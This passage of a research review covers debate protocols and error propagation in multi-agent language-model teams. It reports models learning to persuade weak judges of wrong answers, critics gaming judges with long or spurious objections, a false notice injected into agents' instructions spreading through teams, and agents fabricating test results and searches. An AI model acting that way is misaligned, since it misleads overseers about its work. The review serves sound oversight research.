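(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

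Giving Bob more computing power makes η smaller. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/256, while one who is right 80% of the time can earn at most 0.8/256 plus η. Honesty therefore earns Alice more if η is below about 0.0008, but that is a small difference in reward for training to detect.

Only the first part needs stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the method fails by rejecting true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable where judgements are imprecise, and suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs a computer can check.

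The result holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten, so splitting a claim into 99 studies at once is infeasible. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. An early version had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

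The theorem also assumes that the split is sound, because it requires a rule that gives the right answer to the whole whenever the answers to the parts are right. This assumption matters more for decomposition errors. The protocol handles false subclaims that nobody can find, but not three true subclaims that omit a comparison.

Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, because any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, fails the stability condition. She still hoped that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice, or that a protocol could determine whether the debaters would know which branch held a flaw if there was one. Irving agreed, and added that most later experiments had been too small to detect the problem.

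### A critic who may reject a fragile split

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (October 2026), describes a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim to continue with.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when in fact most do not. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she listed as supporting it. Even if Bob knows nothing about the subject, he can pick a paper from her list at random and have a one in four chance of choosing one she misreported. Over ten such debates, he would have a 94% chance of catching her at least once. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority,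 and Bob may object that the claim is too fragile.

Each debate has at least a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of catching a lie, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking everything in a three-level tree with 99 subclaims per split would take almost a million judgements. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does.

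Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers. When every step of an argument has to hold, the number of judgements therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Doing substantially better would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

Bob's new objection lets him challenge a split only for being fragile. The drug split has three subclaims that all have to be true, so ρ is only 3, and Bob could neither call it fragile nor find a false subclaim. A separate requirement protects the judge. People must be able to verify easily that correct subanswers settle the claim, which may not be possible for a large body of research.

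### Training tests

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. Their models had between one and eight billion parameters and debated questions about long texts, with larger models standing in for the human judge. Training changed very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly at or below zero.

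In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. This drift is a decomposition error, which the training did not directly penalize. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, not merely to scale. But the models were small, the trees shallow and the rewards noisy, so scale could still explain much of it. They also built no test with hidden flaws, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested.

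Debate without recursive splitting has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

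This worked only because the experimenters limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also restricts what a critic can explain, which could matter when the fault lies in the way many parts fit together. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

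Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

### When the small questions are disputed too

All these protocols end with a question that a person can settle. In a May 2026 paper on automating AI safety research, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such questions always exist. Someone assessing whether a new AI model is scheming might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, specially trained model is. Experts may disagree about this subtask, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Existing protocols assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly.

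A bias that all judges share would be worse than scattered disagreement. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always find negatively worded claims less probable. Alice could exploit this bias because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob would then have to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving called systematic human error a big issue. If people's answers would give the wrong result even with every branch of the tree explored, a protocol that explores only one branch can't be expected to correct it.

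Bowkis and colleagues' second objection is that debate usually combines its parts by deduction, which makes no allowance for correlations between them. In their example, ten papers on scheming all share one assumption. Suppose the odds of scheming start even and each paper, taken alone, would cut them to a third. If the papers are independent, the remaining chance of scheming is about 1 in 59,000. If they all repeat the same evidence under the shared assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 4.

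Some of these correlations are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others appear only across a larger group of papers, no two of which are correlated on their own. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time. An assessor could rely on a few key papers to keep the correlations simple, but would then have to trust whoever selected them.

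The stability condition allows for correlated errors, but it depends on knowing how likely each subclaim is to be wrong. If a judge puts that chance at 2% for every paper and ρ is 4, the conclusion should fail at most 8% of the time. But if all the papers share an assumption that the judge has overlooked, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the real risk is at least 20%. Brown-Cohen and Irving mention the related open problem of whether a person given three pieces of evidence can accurately say if they are independent.

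One commenter in the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues doubts that this would lead to false confidence. The commenter expects people to discount AI-written research because they know some of it is bad. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift opinion only as much as thousands of human-written ones would, so the main harm would be lost productivity. That is reassuring if readers discount by about the right amount, but to do that they would need some idea of how many papers share a fault.

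Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, thinks fewer tasks depend on disputed judgement than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many of them a test covered, which replaces part of an overall judgement with many specific checks. The commenter accepts that this doesn't help with combining correlated evidence and can't prove the list is complete. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is also optimistic about experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. It is less optimistic about conceptual work, where the main check is people thinking about it.

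A third commenter thinks the problem is deeper than Bowkis and colleagues do, and compares it with the models banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts estimated the correlations between loans from years when house prices had only risen. Each model was sound for those conditions, but the overall position was disastrously wrong once prices fell. Better methods of combining the estimates would probably not have helped, because nobody involved had an incentive to question the choice of evidence.

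## Planner errors in agent teams

In most agent teams, the decomposer is a language model, often called a planner or orchestrator. It also combines the results and often oversees the workers. Unlike a debate, such a team usually has no agent that gains by attacking the plan.

Researchers have studied these teams by comparing them with single agents on the same tasks, and by putting faults into working teams to see how far the damage spreads.

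### The same agents in five arrangements

Comparisons of teams with single agents often confuse the effect of teamwork with differences in prompts or computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The five arrangements were:

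- a single agent that does everything
- independent agents that never communicate, with a last step that joins their outputs without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which a planner hands out subtasks and checks the results over several rounds
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another and nobody is in charge
- a hybrid, with a planner and some direct messages between workers

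The table compares the single agent with two of the teams.

| Tasks | Solved by a single agent | Change with a central planner | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

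The changes are relative. The +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% of tasks solved to 63.1%, and the −70.0% is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all tasks and team arrangements was −0.3%.

The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. Three agents can assess a merger by working at the same time, with one reading the news, another reading the company's official filings and a third studying the effect on operations. In crafting, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. With a team, the planner assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two subtasks were useless. Splitting a task too finely can do harm even if no worker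 makes a mistake, because the extra messages use up a budget that the task needs.

The whole loss can't be blamed on the planner, though, because independent agents have no planner and did even worse at crafting. Dividing a fixed budget among several agents may cause much of the loss by itself. The experiment can't separate these causes because it compared arrangements of agents rather than good and bad splits of the same task.

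Kim and colleagues also scored each set of tasks for complexity, partly to capture how much later steps depend on earlier ones. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and crafting 0.42, so no one could have predicted from these scores that a planner would help so much with financial analysis and hurt so much with crafting. Their explanation, that financial questions divide into parallel parts and crafting does not, fits the records, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

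They then fitted a statistical model to predict success rates from the language model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373) on combinations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, using only the language model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures explained very little more of the variation. The full version was better at ranking arrangements and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

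The most dependable pattern was that teams tended not to help once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This is mildly encouraging for overseeing hard tasks, but a low single-agent success rate didn't guarantee a gain. Command-line tasks were hard for single agents, and planners made the results worse.

A smaller test compared teams with a weak planner and strong workers to teams with a strong planner and weak workers. On web research, the teams with strong workers did better in all three model families, even though all the work depends on the planner's split. With Anthropic's models, the weak planner with strong workers also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, by 42% to 32%. In the other two families, the all-strong team did best. One possible reason strong workers mattered more is that research questions are easy to split but hard to answer. A strong planner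 might well matter more on tasks that are hard to split.

### Two measures called error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be multiples of a single agent's failure rate. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed on every task would have less than twice its failure rate.

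The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures. They come from an analysis of the text that agents produced during their runs, and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The paper's other measure works at the level of whole tasks:

task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. The paper reports values of about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below applies the formula to the average success rates, which gives slightly lower values.

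| Arrangement | Average success | Trace-level amplification | Task-level, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, a centralised team's task-level amplification was 0.57, meaning it failed just over half as often as a single agent. On crafting, the figure for independent agents was 1.92, so they failed nearly twice as often as a single agent.

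The meaning of the trace-level figure is less clear. Independent agents have the highest value, 17.2, even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. Elsewhere the paper attributes this value to individual mistakes that nobody checks, which are closer to ordinary worker error. The measure also had no detectable effect of its own on success in their statistical model (p = 0.658). So the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 doesn't mean that adding a planner makes a team four times as reliable. Neither measure distinguishes a worker's wrong answer from a planner's bad split.

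### A false statement at the centre of a team

Researchers can know exactly where an error started if they insert it themselves. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team instructions containing a false but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six widely used agent frameworks they tested, every agent eventually did so, including in teams with a reviewer.

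The starting point mattered a great deal. In two of the frameworks, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the workers.

| Framework | Agents affected when the error starts at the hub | When it starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a falsehood in one round from one neighbour who already holds it. If *m* neighbours hold it, the agent adopts it in that round with probability

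1 − (1 − β)<sup>m</sup>

For centralised teams, the best fit was β = 0.67, with no tendency for agents to recover. At that rate, a worker that hears the falsehood from the hub every round has a 67% chance of having adopted it after one round, 89% after two and 96% after three. In teams where all agents talk to each other, β was only 0.37, but an agent with five neighbours who all hold the falsehood would still have a 90% chance of adopting it in a single round.

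The low figures in the last column suggest that the hub accepts its workers' statements less readily than they accept the hub's. Otherwise, an error that started with a worker would soon reach the hub and then everyone else. A hub hears from several workers and can ignore a statement that doesn't fit the others, whereas a worker may hear only from the hub.

Authority probably plays a part too. Xie and colleagues had placed the notice in an agent's basic instructions, which models learn to follow. When they inserted a bare false claim through ordinary messages instead, it usually affected the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. A planner's subtasks also reach the workers as instructions, so a bad split may spread more like the notice than like the bare claim. This is an inference, because the notice was a false statement about the world and the experiment included no bad splits. As a defence,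 a filter that compares each statement with known facts could stop the notice, but it would pass all three drug subclaims because they are true.

The experiment also varied when a correction arrived. Correcting the error at the second message left 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 at the fourth message and 3.9 at the sixth. These figures show how soon later work comes to depend on an early mistake. They aren't evidence that agents become more resistant to correction, because later corrections leave more to clean up almost by definition.

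### Damaged plans

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) insert 15 kinds of fault, two of which resemble decomposition errors. One makes the plan impossible to carry out, for example by making two subtasks wait for each other or by calling for a tool that doesn't exist. The other removes an essential constraint from the plan, so the workers receive an incomplete description of their task. The impossible plan is probably less dangerous, because a missing tool produces an error message, whereas workers can carry out a plan with a missing constraint and produce a wrong result.

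Across three agent systems, designs that loop back and revise earlier work withstood over 40% of the faults that made one-way workflows collapse. This figure includes faults other than damaged plans, but the result is consistent with the earlier ADaPT experiments, where revisable plans did better than fixed ones.

More capable models were not always more robust. One fault, "blind trust", adds an instruction to accept everything a certain agent says as true. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that GPT-5 had a robustness score of 6.3% under this fault, while the open model DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Jia and colleagues attribute such results to the stronger models obeying their instructions strictly. A strictly obedient worker would presumably also carry out a bad subtask exactly as written, while a less obedient one might depart from it and do something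 more useful.

### Lost messages and the hierarchy's weak point

Hierarchies did much worse in the largest of these experiments. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, using three team arrangements and three models. They dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents, or removed part of their content. Flat teams completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.3% for teams working in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchies.

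Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from one kind of message, the evidence that a worker passes to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. Flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others when this message never arrived, and about 42 points more often when it arrived corrupted. There was practically no gap when the lost or corrupted message was an instruction or a tool's result. The deciding agent in a flat team often had another route to the same evidence, while the other teams had only one. The overall gap therefore depends heavily on how often the experimenters blocked or corrupted the evidence messages.

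Switching to a flat team, which provided a second route, rescued between 19% and 27% of failed runs, while switching to a better model rescued at most 4.5%. Repairs that looked elsewhere for the missing evidence worked only if the fault had left at least one route to it intact. This is another case of common-cause error, with the shared cause in how the team is connected rather than in its members.

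Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. A checker could approve a readable message that contained only half the evidence. A planner that leaves out a constraint sends similarly incomplete messages, so most of its omissions would probably give no immediate sign either.

But Zhou and colleagues left the first message alone, because losing the planner's initial assignment might stop the work from starting. Their result therefore concerns messages sent once the task is under way. It doesn't contradict the good results of some centralised teams in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, where every message arrived and planners therefore had the chance to reject workers' wrong answers.

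### How a planner both filters errors and spreads them

The planner has a fair chance of noticing a worker's mistake because it can compare the results from several workers with each other and with the original task. Workers are less able to notice a mistake in how the planner split the task. Each worker sees only one piece and has nothing to compare it with unless it can ask about the rest of the task.

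Kim and colleagues' comparison gives some evidence of the filtering. Independent agents left out necessary context at a rate of 24.1% and contradicted themselves at a rate of 16.8%. With a central planner, these rates fell to 8.3% and 9.1%. However, the team with a planner solved about as many tasks as a single agent (46.3% versus 46.6%) and took almost four times as many turns.

As an invented example of how the two effects combine, suppose a task has ten parts, each worker errs 2% of the time, and the planner catches 80% of these errors. Worker error then ruins 3.9% of tasks instead of 18.3%. If the planner's own splits ruin 5%, the total is 8.7%, less than half the failure rate of a team with a perfect split and no one checking the answers. The planner does better than that team as long as its splits ruin less than about 15% of tasks. At 5%, though, bad splits cause more than half of the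 remaining failures, and better workers can't prevent those.

Repeating the work doesn't remove planner errors either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attributed 56 of 95 failed runs to a faulty plan or policy that would take effect again if the agent returned to an earlier state.

Other remedies assume that faulty agents are a minority the rest can outweigh. This is the approach of Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of computer science that studies how a group can agree when some members send false or conflicting messages. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents withstand faulty members better than teams of traditional software agents do, and proposes giving more weight to more confident agents. In the drug example, though, no worker is faulty, so weighting answers by confidence would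 only strengthen the wrong verdict.

### A million steps without a mistake

The strongest evidence that a team can overcome worker error comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the pile from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. In 2025, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with more.

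In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with MAKER, a system that uses a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Every move is a separate subtask, handled by a fresh call to the model. Each call receives only the rules, the previous move and the current position, so the model can't get lost in a long history. It returns the next move and the new position.

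For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. Suppose each vote is correct with probability *p* and, as the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

The model was wrong on about one move in a thousand. With *p* = 0.999 and independent votes, the formula gives the following results.

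| Lead required | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

Voting works only if different votes seldom contain the same error. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format, and asking again. Long answers tended to come from a model reasoning in circles, and the error rate rose to about 10% for answers over roughly 700 tokens. Repairing badly formatted answers left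 more shared errors than discarding them.

MAKER needed 18 votes to decide one move. The model sometimes read the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg, and so proposed putting disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of its pile. Two of the wrong answers contained this illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted their votes separately. The correct answer won, and further sampling confirmed its lead, but the case shows how a single confusing input can weaken the assumption that errors are scattered.

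The cost grows slowly with the length of the task. Each move needs roughly *k* votes, and the required *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, *s*, so the total cost is proportional to

s × ln(s)

With the same model accuracy, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of three votes for a task of a million moves and four votes for a task of a billion. A task a thousand times as long therefore takes about 1,300 times as much computation.

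Giving each worker more to do soon becomes very expensive. If a worker makes *m* moves, two votes agree only when all *m* moves match. The cost therefore includes a factor of 1/p<sup>m−1</sup>, which is 2.7 for 1,000 moves per worker but about 22,000 for 10,000. This is a good reason to use very small subtasks, if someone knows how to create them.

### What MAKER had from the start

The experimenters already knew how to solve the puzzle, and they put a complete strategy in every worker's prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk to the next peg in a fixed circular order. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The experimenters also made each move a separate subtask and chose what information would pass from one worker to the next.

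Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test only execution, which means carrying out a solution, and not insight, which means working out how to solve the problem. In terms of the earlier failure formula, they nearly eliminated the effect of worker error, *e*, in a task where the decomposition error, *d*, was zero from the start. Decomposition error was also zero in the 2018 amplification experiments, which used hand-coded decomposers.

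An odd number of disks would have shown the difference, because the strategy works only for an even number. With an odd number, it builds the tower on the middle peg, which is the wrong one. With one disk, for example, the first move puts it on the middle peg and the strategy ends there. With 21 disks, MAKER could make over two million moves, each of them legal and exactly what the strategy requires, and finish with the whole tower on the wrong peg. More votes per move would make this outcome more certain. The workers' prompt states the goal, but a worker would have to look far beyond its own move to see that the strategy won't reach it.

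Anyone who looked at the finished tower would notice a mistake, but that can't be assumed for tasks that need scalable oversight. It also helps that the puzzle is famous. Models asked to solve it without being given a strategy most often suggest this one, so a model could probably have done the decomposition too.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards testing that in a small multiplication experiment where the model had to find its own splits. It proposed several ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, each with a way to combine the answers, and further calls to the model chose one proposal by vote. The system repeated this for each simpler problem down to a fixed depth, and also chose the answers by vote. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

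Voting gets around a difficulty Christiano raised in his work on reliability, that three good decomposers may produce three different splits. The voters choose one proposal whole, so the proposals don't need to be identical. But the voters must be able to recognize a good split, which is fairly easy in multiplication because schoolbooks contain several. The calls that propose splits and the calls that vote on them all used the same model, and if they share a blind spot, the vote will approve a faulty split.

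Meyerson and colleagues expect very small subtasks to also make AI systems safer. Each worker sees little, can affect little, and has few chances to conspire with the others, and people can inspect its work separately. But a worker that sees too little of the task to do harm also sees too little to notice that the plan is wrong. That leaves the decomposer to catch such errors, since it is the only part of the system that has to understand the whole task.

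## Where logged agent runs went wrong

Experiments with inserted faults can show how far a known mistake spreads, but not which mistakes agents make when nobody interferes. To find out, researchers read the logs of ordinary runs that failed. Much of this work uses two public collections from 2025.

### Two collections of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks for building agent teams and sorted their failures into 14 types, called MAST. The types fall into three groups: faults of system design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. Human labellers agreed closely on the types, with a kappa of 0.88 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), but on only 15 runs. A language model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 runs.

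System design failures, which fall into five types, make up about 44% of the failures in the latest version. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 42% from an earlier version with about 200 runs.

| System-design failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task's specification | 11.8% |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
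| Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |

This 44% is not the share of failures caused by bad splits, because an agent that repeats a step may have had a good subtask. An agent labeled as disobeying the specification may have ignored a good instruction or followed a planner's bad one. The taxonomy in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) does have a separate group for delegation faults, including "scope distortion".

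*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the other collection, Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 agent teams to answer research questions. Of these, 58 are runs of Magentic-One, in which a planner directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 126 are runs of CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question.

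For every run, three experts marked the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, meaning the mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Identifying that step requires judging how the run would have gone without the mistake. The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels over three rounds, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

### Following one fault through a run

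The decisive step in a failed run may simply carry out a mistake that was already in the plan. Wang and colleagues, whose count of faulty plans and policies appeared in the previous section, therefore tried to trace each failure to its origin. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, how later steps reused it, and where it became visible. They also noted whether anything in the log contradicted the fault, whether anyone flagged it, and what happened next. The form they used has 38 fields, and every claim about timing must cite a specific place in the log.

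One worked example comes from the MAST collection. HyperAgent, a team with a planner and several workers, had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Code attached to one kind of slider stopped the other controls in the window from responding. The planner sent four requests to a worker that searches code and one to a worker that edits it, then asked a third worker, the executor, to test the change.

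The executor wrote and ran a test script. The script opened a window with sliders that had to be moved by hand, so its only output was a routine message about fonts. The executor noted that a person had to operate the chart, but its report still listed the steps of a manual test and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The report ended, "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked the executor for the results, declared the fix tested and ended the run.

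Wang and colleagues place the fault in that last hand-off, where a real observation and an imagined test result arrived in the same message. The planner had the warning but dropped it. The run's MAST labels, disobeying a role and withholding information, don't show that the test never took place. One could also blame the split, because the planner assigned a check that its worker couldn't carry out. The fix may still have been correct.

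### Where the faults entered

Wang and colleagues completed this record for 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. The table shows what the agents were doing when the fault occurred.

| Stage | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Setting the task's scope | 13 |
| Planning and splitting | 24 |
| Carrying out a step | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking | 9 |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 |
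| Finishing | 1 |

In ten of the 13 scope faults, CaptainAgent's manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that answered never received the real question. These ten are clear decomposition errors. The 24 planning faults are harder to classify because the planning stage includes choosing the next action as well as dividing up the work. A bad split or brief therefore started at least ten of the 95 failures and perhaps as many as 37.

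Many of the remaining faults look like worker error. In 25 runs, the fault was a fabrication, such as reporting a search that never happened or giving a tool a made-up file path. Fabrications started 39% of CaptainAgent's failures but only 7% of Magentic-One's. The two systems differ too much for the table to be a guide to agent teams in general.

The origin of the error matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. It came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and later in 11. Correcting only the labelled step in one of those 37 runs would leave the wrong assumption in place, and it could cause another error.

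Claude, a language model, made all of these records after reading each log in full. No person repeated a sample of them, so the exact counts should be read with some caution. Claude's labels were within one step of the human labels in 59% of the Who&When runs, but Claude and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions, and the human labels were also uncertain.

A text search of all 184 Who&When logs, done without relying on the annotations, showed that the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the planner and stopped the run in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those 26, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the planner in 21 of the 25, most often the web-browsing agent. Someone using these labels to improve the system could spend a long time repairing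 the wrong part.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, that evidence was already in the log when the error first occurred.

Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received it and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. In 88% of the runs that had such evidence, no agent acted on it.

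An agent or tool explicitly flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of them, the agent that had made the mistake or its planner flagged it. Another worker did so in only three, which fits the earlier point that workers who see one piece of a task have little to compare it with. Teams tried some response in 34 runs, including some without an explicit flag, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, a planner noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and wrote a new plan that kept the belief causing it.

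The study found no successful repairs because of how it selected runs and faults. It included only failed runs, and in each one it recorded a fault whose consequences reached the end, so any fault that a team fully repaired would not have qualified. This selection also makes unused evidence look more common than it is across all runs, because teams that use such evidence are more likely to succeed, and the study excluded successful runs. Readers also cannot calculate from these logs how often agent teams fail.

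### Early errors and late symptoms

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, 610 of them successful, so failed runs can be compared with successful ones. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and attempted tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Each agent worked alone, so the results concern when errors occur and the response to them, not how tasks are split between workers. A model drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

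Error messages and other warning signs were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But the agent responded to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Part of this difference may be that agents in failed runs had less time to respond before it was too late. Making a mistake did not distinguish the groups either, since the agent had recovered from at least one in 71% of successful runs.

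The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The point after which the agent never got back on track, which Zhao and colleagues judged in hindsight, came at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at around step 16. In 39% of failed runs, the agent had no steps in which to recover after the decisive error, while in 44% it had at least three.

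In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. Every later command worked until step 23, when the agent tried to save the site to the repository and found that the folder wasn't in one. Anyone checking the steps in between one at a time would have found well-written pages.

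The runs that Wang and colleagues studied have a similar pattern. In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run's length, or 5.5 steps, later.

Percentages like these make faults look earlier than they are, because a run often continues long after it goes wrong. Suppose a task should take 14 steps and the agent makes its fatal mistake at step 7, halfway through. If the run continues until step 27, the mistake appears to come only 26% of the way through. In the coding study, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. Another 24% went on to repair the wrong problem, with a median of 21 further steps. The number of steps between the error and its first visible sign doesn't have this bias, and it is large enough for the agent to do a good deal of wasted work.

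In 58% of failed runs in the coding study, the decisive error was misusing or ignoring information the agent had or could have checked, rather than a lack of skill. The most common case (31%) was acting on an unverified assumption. In another 15%, the agent neglected a requirement stated in the task.

Zhao and colleagues also took 600 of the runs, half of them failures, and had a model read only the opening part of each and judge whether the run could no longer succeed. The model caught 18% of the runs that could no longer succeed when given only the task's name, and 29% when given the task's requirements. For runs that had neglected a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. An agent that leaves something out can look competent to an overseer who doesn't know what the task required.

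### Longer runs and hidden damage

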